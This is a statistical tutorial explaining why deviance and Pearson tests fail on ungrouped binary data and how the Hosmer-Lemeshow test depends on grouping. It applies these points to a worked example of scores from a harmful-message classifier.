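# Goodness-of-fit and calibration tests for classifiers when each case has a single yes-or-no label

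## What is being tested, and on which data

A probabilistic classifier gives each case, such as a message or a patient, a *score* between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the case belongs to the positive class. If the positive class is "harmful", a score of 0.3 means the classifier estimates a 30% chance that the message is harmful. The *label* is the yes-or-no outcome that a reviewer or a later event supplies. Goodness-of-fit and calibration tests compare scores with labels to check whether the scores are correct as probabilities.

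Most of these tests come from work on logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of a case's inputs into a probability, and much of their use is in medicine. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) counts more than fifty of them. The same tests apply to guard models and activation probes, two kinds of classifier that AI developers use for safety. Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and activation probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations.

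### One label per case

A single label cannot show whether a score was right, so judging a score takes many cases. If a score of 0.3 is right, seven in ten messages with that score should be harmless, so one harmless message does not prove the score wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of those forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after 8 of them, or 53%.

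The older tests rely on having many cases with the same input values. Each combination of input values is called a *covariate pattern*. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, gives a small example with two inputs. Two cases share the inputs (1.5, 0), and one of them is positive. Four share (2.3, 1), and three of them are positive. A tester can compare the second pattern's observed frequency, 0.75, with the model's probability for that pattern. If four cases instead have different values for the first input, 1.5, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.4, each pattern contains one case and its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1.

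Data of this second sort are *ungrouped binary data*, which many statisticians call sparse, and in which each case has one yes-or-no outcome and its own combination of inputs. One continuous input, such as age, is usually enough to produce them, and free text nearly always does, since few messages repeat word for word. Deviance and Pearson's chi-square, the two textbook measures of fit, do not work on such data, so a tester has to pool cases with different inputs. Comparing cases by their inputs leads to a stricter notion of a right probability than pooling them by their scores.

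### Calibration, discrimination and correct specification

*Calibration* is agreement between scores and frequencies: among cases with a score of 0.3, 30% are positive. With Y for the label (1 or 0), X for the inputs and f(X) for the score, Silva Filho and colleagues define a calibrated binary classifier by the condition

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every score s.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a classifier with no ability to rank and 1 for a perfect ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that AUROC depends only on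 ranks. Dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even the women at the highest risk would then appear safe.

Suppose that 20 of 100 messages are harmful. One classifier gives each harmful message a score of 0.02 and each harmless one 0.01. It ranks the messages perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its scores imply 1.2 harmful messages instead of 20, and a filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would block nothing. Another classifier gives all 100 messages the base rate, 0.20. It is calibrated, because 20% of the messages with that score are harmful, but it is useless for moderation, because its AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold blocks either every message or none.

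*Correct specification* is a stronger property than calibration. It requires the right probability for every combination of inputs: f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, calls this property "strong calibration" and the weaker one "auto-calibration", and proves by averaging that the first implies the second: if every score is the true probability for its inputs, the true probabilities of all cases that share the score s average to s.

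The converse is false, as a toy example of Gatti's shows (I have divided his numbers by 20 so that they read as probabilities). Half of all messages are of kind A, with a true probability of harm of 0.10. A quarter are of kind B, at 0.30, and a quarter are of kind C, at 0.50. A classifier gives A a score of 0.10 and gives both B and C a score of 0.40. Messages with a score of 0.40 are half B and half C, so 40% of them are harmful and the classifier is calibrated. Yet its score is wrong for every message of kinds B and C. If B and C were two languages, the classifier would overstate harm in one and understate it in the other, and a tester who looked only at scores and labels would miss both errors.

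Gatti also writes both properties as conditions on expected values, which shows what a given test can detect. A classifier is calibrated exactly when the expected value of (Y − f(X)) · h(f(X)) is zero for every function h of the score. It is correctly specified exactly when the expected value of (Y − f(X)) · g(X) is zero for every function g of the inputs. Both conditions apply only to functions for which the expected value exists. No finite sample is enough to check all these functions, so in practice a test checks some of them and cannot detect a fault that leaves those expected values at zero. Setting h to 1 everywhere checks only that the average score equals the overall share of positives. Setting h to 1 inside a band of scores and 0 outside it checks the same thing within the band, which is the idea behind grouped tests.

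Clinical statisticians often use the four increasingly strict levels of calibration described by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) in *Calibration*. Mean calibration is agreement between the average score and the overall event rate. Weak calibration concerns the calibration intercept and slope, the two coefficients from a logistic regression of the labels on the logit of the scores, where the logit of s is log(s/(1 − s)). Good calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1; a slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Moderate calibration is calibration as defined above. Strong calibration is correct specification, which Van Calster and colleagues call a "utopic goal".

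### A running example

The following data are invented and simple enough to work through by hand. A classifier scores 1,000 messages, and reviewers label each one harmful or harmless. We sort the messages by score and split them into five groups of 200.

| Group | Messages | Mean score | Expected harmful | Labelled harmful | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 2 | 1% |
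| 2 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 6 | 3% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 18 | 9% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 60 | 30% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 138 | 69% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.204 | 204 | 224 | 22.4% |

The expected number of harmful messages in a group is the sum of its scores, and hand calculations replace each message's score with its group's mean score. The groups are only a convenience, since the messages all differ and the data remain ungrouped. The ranking looks sound because the share of harmful messages rises from group to group, but the scores seem too high at the bottom and too low at the top.

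### Three jobs with one name

Writers use "calibration" to describe tests, measures and methods. A calibration *test* checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce the gaps in the table, such as 138 harmful messages where the scores add up to 120. A calibration *measure* gives the size of the gaps, which run from 1 to 9 percentage points in the example, but not whether chance could explain them. A calibration *method*, or recalibration, changes the scores using a function learned from labelled data, for instance by raising 0.60 towards 0.69. Ebrahim and El-Kotory call the tests in their benchmark "calibration algorithms" and warn readers that machine-learning researchers normally use such terms for recalibration.

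Whether a test rejects calibration depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the miscalibration, so the test result alone does not establish how large the miscalibration is. For example, a classifier might give every message a score of 0.10 when 11% are harmful. With 1,000 labels, that gap of one percentage point is about one standard deviation of the chance variation in the observed rate, and a test will usually miss it. The same gap is more than ten standard deviations with 100,000 labels, and a test will almost always reject calibration. Whether the gap is worth repairing depends on what the scores are used for.

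### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the classifier is calibrated or that the model is correctly specified. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one in the data. Computing it requires the *reference distribution*, which is the distribution of the discrepancy when the null hypothesis is true. A test's *size* is how often it rejects a correct model (the usual target is 5%), and its *power* is how often it rejects a wrong one.

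The totals in the running example make a simple test. If the scores are right, the number of harmful messages varies around 204 with a variance equal to the sum of s(1 − s) over all messages. This sum is 116.9, so the standard deviation is 10.8. The observed total of 224 lies 1.85 standard deviations away, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and a test at the 5% level does not reject. But the two top groups together have 28 more harmful messages than expected and the three lower groups have 8 fewer, so part of the misfit cancels in the total. The top group alone is 2.6 standard deviations out. (Someone who picks that group after seeing the table should discount the figure somewhat, since the worst of five groups will often look bad by chance.)

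A large p-value therefore does not show good fit. It can result from good calibration, but also from too few labels or a test that misses the fault. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) attribute this difficulty to making calibration the null hypothesis, which data can reject but never establish. To establish approximate calibration, a tester has to reverse the hypotheses and try to reject the claim that the scores are off by more than some tolerable amount. Large p-values are still commonly misread as showing good calibration. For example, *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a clinical study of bleeding in patients with cirrhosis, treats any p-value above 0.05 as "acceptance" of good calibration.

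Ebrahim and El-Kotory give an example where that reading is wrong. They fitted a logistic regression for low birth weight to 188 births and left out two interactions (terms that let the effect of one input depend on another) that earlier researchers had found in the same data. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the most widely used grouped test, gave p = 0.26, and McCullagh's test, one of the strongest in their simulations, gave p = 0.94. Only two of the ten results they list fell below 0.05, and both came from tests whose reference distributions are only approximate on such data. The example is more about correct specification than calibration. A model without the interactions gives wrong probabilities for some mothers, but its errors may largely cancel among mothers with the same score, which would leave little for a test that uses only scores and labels to detect.

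### Fitted models and frozen classifiers

Here, a *fitted model* is one tested on the same data that set its coefficients, and a *frozen classifier* is one tested on labelled cases not used to build it. The same statistic can need different reference distributions in the two situations, because fitting has already pulled the fitted model's scores towards the labels used to test it.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a logistic regression, chooses the coefficients so that the differences between label and score sum to zero over the training cases. They also sum to zero after each difference is multiplied by the case's value for any one input. The expected and observed totals therefore match on the training data, however poor the model, so the gap of 20 in the running example could not occur there. By contrast, a gap of about 10 is ordinary for a frozen classifier with correct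 scores. The calibration intercept and slope are also uninformative on the training data, because they are always 0 and 1. The logit of the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the differences multiplied by the logit also sum to zero, and the calibration regression returns 0 and 1 exactly when this sum and the sum of the differences are both zero.

Ebrahim describes how the GiViTI test, which Italian researchers developed for clinical models, handles this difference. The test fits a polynomial curve of outcomes against the logit of the scores and compares it with perfect calibration. For a frozen classifier, the search for a suitable curve starts from a straight line. For a model tested on the data it was fitted to, a straight line always matches perfect calibration, so the search has to start from a quadratic and the test needs a different reference distribution. Using the frozen version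 on a fitted model tends to miss miscalibration. Penalties on the coefficients, which are common in machine learning, make the match inexact, but the training labels still influence the scores.

The usual names for these situations can mislead. In Ebrahim's thesis, "internal validation" means a check on the fitting data. For Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, it means a check on the population that the training data came from, for instance with a random part of the data held back. If the held-back part was not used to build the classifier, the classifier counts as frozen there, whatever the check is called.

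### What to settle before choosing a test

A tester should first establish whether the classifier is fitted or frozen with respect to the test labels. If someone used those labels to recalibrate the scores, the recalibrated classifier is fitted to them, even if the underlying network has not changed.

The next choice is the population, because scores that are calibrated for one population may not be for another. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and later checked on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The scores were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher *prevalence*, the share of positive cases, might suggest they would be too low. Because calibration can differ this much between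 populations, a test on public benchmark prompts shows little about calibration on the traffic of a particular chat service.

Which faults matter depends on how the score is used. If reviewers read messages from the highest score down until they run out of time, only the order matters, so calibration does not need testing. If a filter acts at a threshold, the scores near that threshold must be calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues show that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that minimises expected loss is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from one false positive and one false negative. When wrongly blocking a message is four times as bad as letting a harmful one through, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the scores are miscalibrated, this rule puts the threshold in the wrong place. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite two British models of cardiovascular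 risk with nearly equal AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

Some uses need the probability itself. For example, an operator might add up the scores to estimate how much harmful material passes through a service. That estimate depends on scores across the whole range. In the running example, the operator would report 204 harmful messages, but reviewers found 224.

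## Why deviance and Pearson's chi-square fail with one label per case

The statistics program R prints a *residual deviance* and its degrees of freedom with every logistic regression. UNC's course page *Lecture 13* (2012) describes the usual quick check: if the model fits, the deviance should be close to its degrees of freedom, and a much larger value is a sign of misfit. It also notes that the check does not apply when each case has a single yes-or-no label.

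### Data with repeated patterns

The *log-likelihood* of a model is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labels that actually occurred. *Deviance* is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the model and the *saturated model*, which has one parameter per observation and so fits as closely as any model can. When many cases share each covariate pattern, the whole pattern counts as one observation, and the saturated model gives each pattern its observed frequency. Suppose pattern j has m_j cases, y_j of them positive, and the model's probability for it is π_j. The deviance is then

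D = 2 Σ [ y_j log( y_j / (m_j π_j) ) + (m_j − y_j) log( (m_j − y_j) / (m_j (1 − π_j)) ) ],

and Pearson's chi-square is

X² = Σ (y_j − m_j π_j)² / ( m_j π_j (1 − π_j) ).

Both formulas compare the observed count in each pattern with the expected count. In a large pattern, the observed count varies roughly normally around the expected count, so X² is roughly a sum of squared standard normal variables and approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of patterns minus the number of fitted coefficients. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and the variance is twice that. For large patterns, D is close to X² and has approximately the same distribution.

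Rodríguez's *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* gives a common rule of thumb for "large": the expected counts of positives and negatives should all exceed 1, and 80% of them should exceed 5. A UCLA course page gives a minimum of only five cases per pattern. That is too lenient when positives are rare, since five messages that each have a 0.02 probability of being positive have an expected positive count of 0.1.

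An example in the help pages of the statistics package Minitab shows that the deviance test can reject a correct model when the cases are not grouped. The example has 500 cases, 100 in each of five predictor patterns, and a model with three coefficients that is known to be correct. When the cases are grouped by pattern, the deviance is 3.78 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.15), so the test does not reject the model. When the same cases are entered one per row, the coefficients stay the same, but the deviance becomes 552.03 on 497 degrees of freedom (p = 0.044), so the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

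### The labels drop out of the deviance

With one label per row, the saturated model gives every positive case a probability of 1 and every negative case a probability of 0. The labels that occurred then have probability 1, and the log-likelihood is log 1 = 0. Dalgaard (2011), in *GLM output for deviance and loglikelihood*, points out that binary data are almost the only kind for which this happens. The deviance is therefore −2 times the log-likelihood of the model itself:

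D = −2 Σ [ y_i log π_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − π_i) ].

Write η_i for the logit of π_i. Since log π_i = η_i + log(1 − π_i), this becomes

D = −2 Σ [ y_i η_i + log(1 − π_i) ].

The labels now appear only in the sum of y_i η_i. For a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the differences y_i − π_i sum to zero after each is multiplied by its logit, as the comparison of fitted and frozen classifiers above explained. The sum of y_i η_i therefore equals the sum of π_i η_i, and fitted probabilities can replace the labels:

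D = −2 Σ [ π_i η_i + log(1 − π_i) ] = 2 Σ H(π_i), where H(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π).

H is the *entropy* of a yes-or-no event, a measure of how uncertain the event is. It is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and highest when the probability is 0.5, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The deviance of a logistic model fitted to ungrouped data is therefore twice the total entropy of the model's own probabilities.

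The labels affect D only through the fitted coefficients. Two sets of labels that give the same coefficients on the same inputs therefore have the same deviance, even if one follows the model closely and the other departs from it systematically. In *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression*, Tygert and Ward (2013) give an equivalent formula, which they credit to McCullagh and Nelder's 1989 textbook, among others. They conclude that deviance is "not terribly helpful" for judging fit.

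The simplest example is a model with only an intercept, fitted to 100 messages. It predicts the overall share of harmful messages as each message's probability of being harmful. If 50 of the messages are harmful, D is 200 × 0.693 = 138.6 on 99 degrees of freedom, and the chi-square distribution gives p ≈ 0.005. If 10 are harmful, D is 200 × 0.325 = 65.0, and p ≈ 0.997. The first model appears to fit badly and the second extremely well, but D doesn't depend on which messages are harmful. It would be 138.6 whether the 50 harmful messages were spread evenly over all topics and languages or were the only 50 messages in one language.

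Each case contributes 2H(π) to the deviance, while the chi-square distribution assumes an average contribution of about 1. 2H(π) is about 1 when π is about 0.2 or 0.8. Fitted probabilities between those values make the test more likely to reject the model, and more extreme ones make it less likely to. Minitab's advice that the ungrouped test is likely to reject a good model is therefore right only for mid-range probabilities. For rare harms, where most probabilities are far below 0.2, the usual error is accepting a bad model.

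The formula also covers *separable* training sets, in which some weighted sum of the inputs places every positive case above every negative one. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution. As the coefficients grow, the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1, every entropy shrinks, and the deviance goes to 0, the value that Kulich (2026), in *NMST412/NMFM402 Generalized Linear Models*, reserves for a "perfect fit". Training sets with more inputs than cases are usually separable, even with random labels. An activation probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training messages can easily be in this position, and a training deviance near 0 is no evidence that its scores will be right on new messages. (A penalty on the coefficients keeps them finite, but the entropy formula is then only approximate.)

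### A better reference distribution is not enough

A tester could compute the p-value by simulation instead of from the chi-square distribution. They would repeatedly draw new labels from the fitted model, refit the model to those labels, and count how often the simulated deviance is at least as large as the real one. This corrects the size of the test but doesn't add information that the statistic lacks.

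Tygert and Ward ran such simulations, four million per p-value, on a classic data set of 39 cases with two inputs. They tested the intercept-only model, which ignores both inputs. The deviance had a p-value of 0.25 because 20 of the 39 labels are positive, which is as even a split as 39 labels allow, and about a quarter of the simulated data sets were equally even. Another statistic, computed by sorting the cases by the predictions of a regression on both inputs and then accumulating the differences between label and fitted probability, had a p-value of 0.0000003. In a second data set, with 575 cases and 11 inputs, the two p-values were 0.52 and 0.00001. A model that gives every case the base rate is calibrated, so the fault here is one of specification, the sort of fault that textbooks use deviance to detect.

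Deviance can still appear to have some power. In a small simulation by Ebrahim, the true logit was x + 0.5x², with x spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the fitted model left out the squared term. The deviance test rejected this model more often as the sample grew, but at 500 cases it still rejected in fewer than 80% of data sets. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test reached 80% at about 150 cases, and Pearson's test never rejected.

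Leaving out a term that matters lowers the likelihood and so raises the deviance, but the tester does not know what the right model's deviance would have been. In Ebrahim's set-up, the entropy formula gives about 0.97 per case for the right model. This is close to the value of 1 expected under the chi-square distribution, so the test could detect an increase. With rarer positives, the same increase could leave the deviance D far below its degrees of freedom, and with probabilities nearer 0.5, the test would reject the right model too.

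### Pearson's statistic

Pearson's chi-square has a somewhat better reputation for sparse data. Agresti and Yang (1987), in *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*, found its distribution closer to chi-square than that of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is the deviance. Their tables had few cases per cell. With one label per case, a little algebra shows what remains of the statistic. Because y_i is 0 or 1, (y_i − π_i)² equals π_i(1 − π_i) + (y_i − π_i)(1 − 2π_i), and so

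X² = n + Σ (y_i − π_i) · (1 − 2π_i) / ( π_i (1 − π_i) ).

On grouped data, every gap between observed and expected counts increases X², whichever way it goes, because the gaps are squared. On ungrouped data, X² is the constant n plus a weighted sum of unsquared differences, so positive and negative terms can cancel. In the terms used earlier for calibration, X² tests a single function h of the score, with large weights for extreme scores and a weight of zero at 0.5.

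In the intercept-only model, all the weights are equal and the differences sum to zero, so X² is exactly n. For 100 messages, X² is 100 on 99 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.45, whether 10 or 50 of them are harmful and regardless of which ones. In richer models X² is not exactly n, but it can stay close to n even when the fit is poor. Minitab's second example has 4,500 cases in nine patterns of 500 and a model that wrongly omits an interaction. With one case per row, X² is 4,504.84 on 4,497 degrees of freedom (p = 0.46), but when the cases are grouped into the nine patterns, it is 66.06 on 6 degrees of freedom and the test decisively rejects the model.

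The spread of X² is also wrong. If a case's predicted probability π is right, its contribution to X² has a mean of 1, as the chi-square distribution requires, but a variance of 1/(π(1 − π)) − 4 instead of 2. One harmful message with a predicted probability of harm of 0.001 adds 999 to the statistic. In their benchmark, Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that both classical tests sometimes rejected correct models far too often and sometimes almost never rejected wrong ones.

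Standardised Pearson tests keep X² but replace the chi-square mean and variance with better ones. Farrington (1996), in *On Assessing Goodness-of-Fit of Generalized Linear-Models to Sparse Data*, modified the statistic itself. Kuss (2002), in *Global goodness‐of‐fit tests in logistic regression with sparse data*, reported good size and power for Farrington's test, but Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that it essentially never rejects. Kuss defined sparse data as having few cases per covariate pattern, whereas Ebrahim and El-Kotory's newer benchmark has exactly one. With one case per pattern, the variance of Farrington's statistic is zero.

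### The deviance of a frozen classifier

For a frozen classifier, no fitting has forced the weighted differences to sum to zero, so the labels do not drop out. With s_i for the score of case i, the deviance is

D = 2 Σ H(s_i) − 2 Σ (y_i − s_i) · logit(s_i).

This is 2n times the *log loss*, the average of −log(probability given to the label that occurred), which machine-learning researchers routinely report. It does depend on how labels compare with scores, but the chi-square distribution is still the wrong reference for it. The table shows the mean and variance of one case's contribution when that case's score is right.

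| Score | Deviance: mean | Deviance: variance | Pearson: mean | Pearson: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.74 | 1 | 7.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 1 | 47.0 |
| Chi-square presumes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the most extreme. A classifier that gives each of 100 messages a score of 0.5 has a deviance of 138.6 even if every message is harmful, because a score of 0.5 assigns both labels the same probability.

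In the running example, the log loss is 0.351 and the deviance D is about 702. The classifier has no coefficients fitted to these labels, so D has 1,000 degrees of freedom and its nominal p-value is practically 1. But a grouped test on the same five groups rejects calibration at the 5% level. If the scores were right, D would average 743, not 1,000, the mean of the chi-square distribution. Standardised log loss, a test for frozen classifiers, is based on comparing D with the average expected under the scores, here 743.

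The observed deviance is below even 743. When low scores are too high and high scores are too low, the more likely label under each score occurs more often than the score implies, which lowers the deviance. A one-sided test that rejects only when the deviance is large cannot detect this miscalibration, even with the right reference distribution. Pearson's statistic is also low in the example, at about 820 on 1,000 degrees of freedom.

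### Why more data does not help

The chi-square distribution for deviance comes from Wilks' theorem, which concerns two *nested* models, meaning the smaller is a special case of the larger. If the smaller model is correct, twice the gap in log-likelihood approaches a chi-square distribution as the sample grows, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters. The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed.

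With five patterns, the saturated model has five parameters however many cases there are, and each estimate improves as more cases share its pattern. With free text, each new message adds a parameter estimated from a single label, so the estimate is 0 or 1 and does not improve as the sample grows. Kulich gives this growth in parameters as the reason the theorem does not cover the deviance unless all inputs are discrete. Ebrahim credits Farrington with the corresponding result that the chi-square limit does not hold if the number of cases per pattern tends to a finite constant as the sample grows. In 2002 Kuss described the poor behaviour of both tests on sparse data as long known.

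A larger sample can make the error worse. With half of the messages harmful, the intercept-only model has a nominal p-value of 0.005 at 100 messages. At 1,000 messages, its deviance is 1,386 on 999 degrees of freedom, and the nominal p-value is below one in a trillion, even if every message really has a 50% chance of being harmful.

The saturated model also depends on whether each row of the data is a pattern or a single case. In Minitab's example with nine patterns, the wrong model has a deviance of 67.48 on 6 degrees of freedom with one row per pattern and 6,004.05 on 4,497 with one row per case. The difference, 5,936.57, is the ungrouped deviance of a model that reproduces all nine observed frequencies exactly. That model has nine parameters, which leaves 4,491 degrees of freedom, so the ungrouped test would reject it overwhelmingly. The ungrouped test also rejects the wrong model, but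 it would reject any model of these nine patterns.

Software output may not show which saturated model was used to compute the deviance. In *Saturated model in binomial glm*, Venables (2011) replied to a user who had modelled 4,526 university applications by gender and department. The user's table had 24 rows, one for each combination of gender, department and decision, with the number of applicants as a weight. R reported a deviance of 5,187.488 on 17 degrees of freedom. Venables expanded the table to one row per applicant and got the same deviance on 4,519 degrees of freedom. Because the 24 rows kept admitted and rejected applicants separate, the saturated model still gave every row a probability of 0 or 1, and the 17 degrees of freedom were based only on the number of rows.

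When many cases share the same inputs, a tester can fix this problem by grouping them by covariate pattern before testing. Rodríguez adds that if a few patterns account for most of the cases, the tester can compare observed and expected counts for those patterns alone. A service that receives the same spam message thousands of times could do this for that message, but not for the rest of its traffic.

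### Differences in deviance remain valid

Deviance is still useful for comparing two nested models fitted to the same cases. Subtracting one deviance from the other cancels the saturated model's log-likelihood and leaves twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, as UNC's lecture shows. The number of extra parameters is fixed, so Wilks' theorem applies. SAS Institute (2007), citing McCullagh and Nelder in its software documentation, calls the chi-square approximation "usually quite accurate" for such differences. Kulich calls this test the preferred tool for deciding whether a generalised linear model needs more terms.

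Suppose the 100 messages, 50 of them harmful, are in two languages, with 15 of 50 harmful in the first and 35 of 50 in the second. The intercept-only model has a deviance of 138.6. Adding a language term gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and a deviance of 122.2. The difference between the two deviances can be compared with a chi-square distribution, even though neither deviance can be on its own. The difference is 16.5 on 1 degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.00005, so the language term belongs in the model. This difference equals the deviance of the intercept-only model when the messages are grouped by language.

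The comparison can detect only the misfit that the added terms describe. If harm also depends on message length, a test of the language term will not reveal it, and a significant result for language does not show that the larger model fits. The analyst also has to choose the terms in advance. Kulich warns that when an analyst runs a series of deviance tests while building a model, the procedure as a whole no longer keeps its nominal 5% level.

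## The Hosmer-Lemeshow test and the limits of grouping

Messages that differ in every input can still have similar scores, so a tester can pool them by score instead of by covariate pattern. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed this grouping in 1980. Allison (2014), in *Measures of Fit for Logistic Regression*, describes their test as the de facto standard in almost all statistical software, although he recommends against it.

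### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the cases by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into G groups of roughly equal size. Most programs use ten groups, which medical statisticians call "deciles of risk".
3. In each group, count the positive cases (O_g) and add up the scores to get the expected count (E_g).
4. Square the difference between the two counts and divide it by n_g · s̄_g · (1 − s̄_g), where n_g is the number of cases in the group and s̄_g is their mean score. This is the variance the count would have if every case in the group had the mean score.
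5. Add up the results and compare the total with a chi-square distribution. A large total is evidence of poor fit.

The statistic is therefore

C = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / [ n_g s̄_g (1 − s̄_g) ],

which is Pearson's chi-square with score groups in place of covariate patterns. In the running example, the five groups give the following contributions.

| Group | Labelled harmful | Expected | Difference | Variance | Contribution |
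|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3.92 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 9.50 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | −2 | 18.00 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 37.50 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 138 | 120 | +18 | 48.00 | 6.75 |
| Total | 224 | 204 | +20 | | 12.34 |

More than half of the total comes from the top group. A total of 12.34 on 5 degrees of freedom has a p-value of 0.030, so the test rejects calibration at the 5% level.

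### Degrees of freedom

The classifier in the example is frozen, so its scores do not depend on the test labels, and the test should use G degrees of freedom. If the scores are right, each group's difference is roughly normal with a mean of zero, and the differences are independent across groups. With five groups, the test statistic is then roughly the sum of five squared standard normal variables.

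For a fitted model, the labels have already influenced the scores, which makes the differences smaller. Surjanovic and Loughin (2021), in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, restate the theory from the 1980 paper. If the model has d coefficients, including the intercept, and there are more groups than coefficients, C approaches the distribution of

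χ²(G − d) + λ₁χ²(1) + … + λ_dχ²(1).

The weights λ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the distribution of the inputs and on the true coefficients, so no single table of p-values covers every model. Hosmer and Lemeshow found in simulations that a chi-square distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom was a good approximation in various settings. The 2 comes from these simulations rather than from a count of anything in the model, so it stays the same whether the model has three inputs or eight.

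Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, uses both rules for a model of intensive-care patients. With ten groups, he uses 8 degrees of freedom for the 37,913 patients in the development data and 10 for the 4,212 in the validation data.

Software usually assumes that the model is fitted. According to SAS's *Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, for example, its logistic regression procedure subtracts 2 from the number of groups, G, to get the degrees of freedom, unless the user changes the DFREDUCE option. In the running example, this would leave 3 degrees of freedom and lower the p-value from 0.030 to 0.006. Subtracting 2 for a frozen classifier makes the test reject correct classifiers too often. Under the chi-square distribution, it rejects them about 11% of the time with ten groups and 17% with five, instead of 5%. Using G degrees of freedom for a fitted model lowers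 the rejection rate for correct models to about 2% with ten groups and makes real misfit harder to detect.

### The result depends on the groups

Nothing in the theory fixes the number of groups or the position of the cuts, and both can change the verdict. Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, fitted one model of low birth weight to 189 births in six statistics packages. All six gave the same coefficients and standard errors, and all six used ten groups. The test results differed:

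| Package | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BMDP | 18.11 | 0.020 |
| SYSTAT | 14.70 | 0.065 |
| LogXact | 13.08 | 0.109 |
| Stata | 12.59 | 0.127 |
| Statistix | 12.11 | 0.147 |
| SAS | 11.83 | 0.159 |

The packages used different rules for choosing the cut points. Ties (cases with equal scores) did not cause the different results, because the researchers had removed them by adding a small random number to each mother's age and weight. A seventh version, with cuts at fixed probabilities instead of deciles, gave p = 0.35. Hosmer and colleagues, two of whom had invented the test, concluded that a decision based on such tests may depend more on the cut points than on the model's fit.

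When scores tie, a program also has to decide whether to split the tied cases between groups. SAS keeps them together, which can leave fewer groups than the user asked for. A program that splits them can give a different p-value each time someone reorders the rows. Surjanovic and Loughin report that Bertolini and colleagues described this problem in 2000. Classifiers that round their scores to two decimals, or that score most harmless messages exactly 0.01, will produce many ties.

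Changing the number of groups can have an even larger effect. Allison modelled whether 753 married women were in the labour force. Stata gave p = 0.0499 with ten groups, 0.11 with nine and 0.64 with eleven. He also found that the test can mislead an analyst who is adding terms to a model. Adding the square of work experience, a highly significant term (p = 0.002), worsened the nine-group result from p = 0.11 to p = 0.06. Adding an interaction between education and experience, which had no detectable effect (p = 0.68), improved the ten-group result from p = 0.05 to p = 0.33.

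Allison's ten-group table shows why small changes to the grouping matter so much. In the fourth group, 24 of 75 women were in the labour force, against 34.2 expected. In the fifth, 48 of 75 were, against 41.4 expected. These two groups contribute 7.9 of the total statistic of 15.6. Merged, they have an observed count of 72 and an expected count of 75.6, and contribute only 0.3. The statistic falls to 8.1 on 7 degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from 0.048 to about 0.33. Merging two neighbouring groups therefore reverses the verdict at the 5% level, whether the original gap reflects a real fault in the model or chance.

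The running example behaves the same way. The table below uses the same scores and labels throughout and changes only the grouping.

| Grouping | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | 12.34 | 5 | 0.030 |
| 1–3 and 4–5 | 10.02 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 1 and 2–5 | 4.25 | 2 | 0.12 |
| All in one | 2.46 | 1 | 0.12 |

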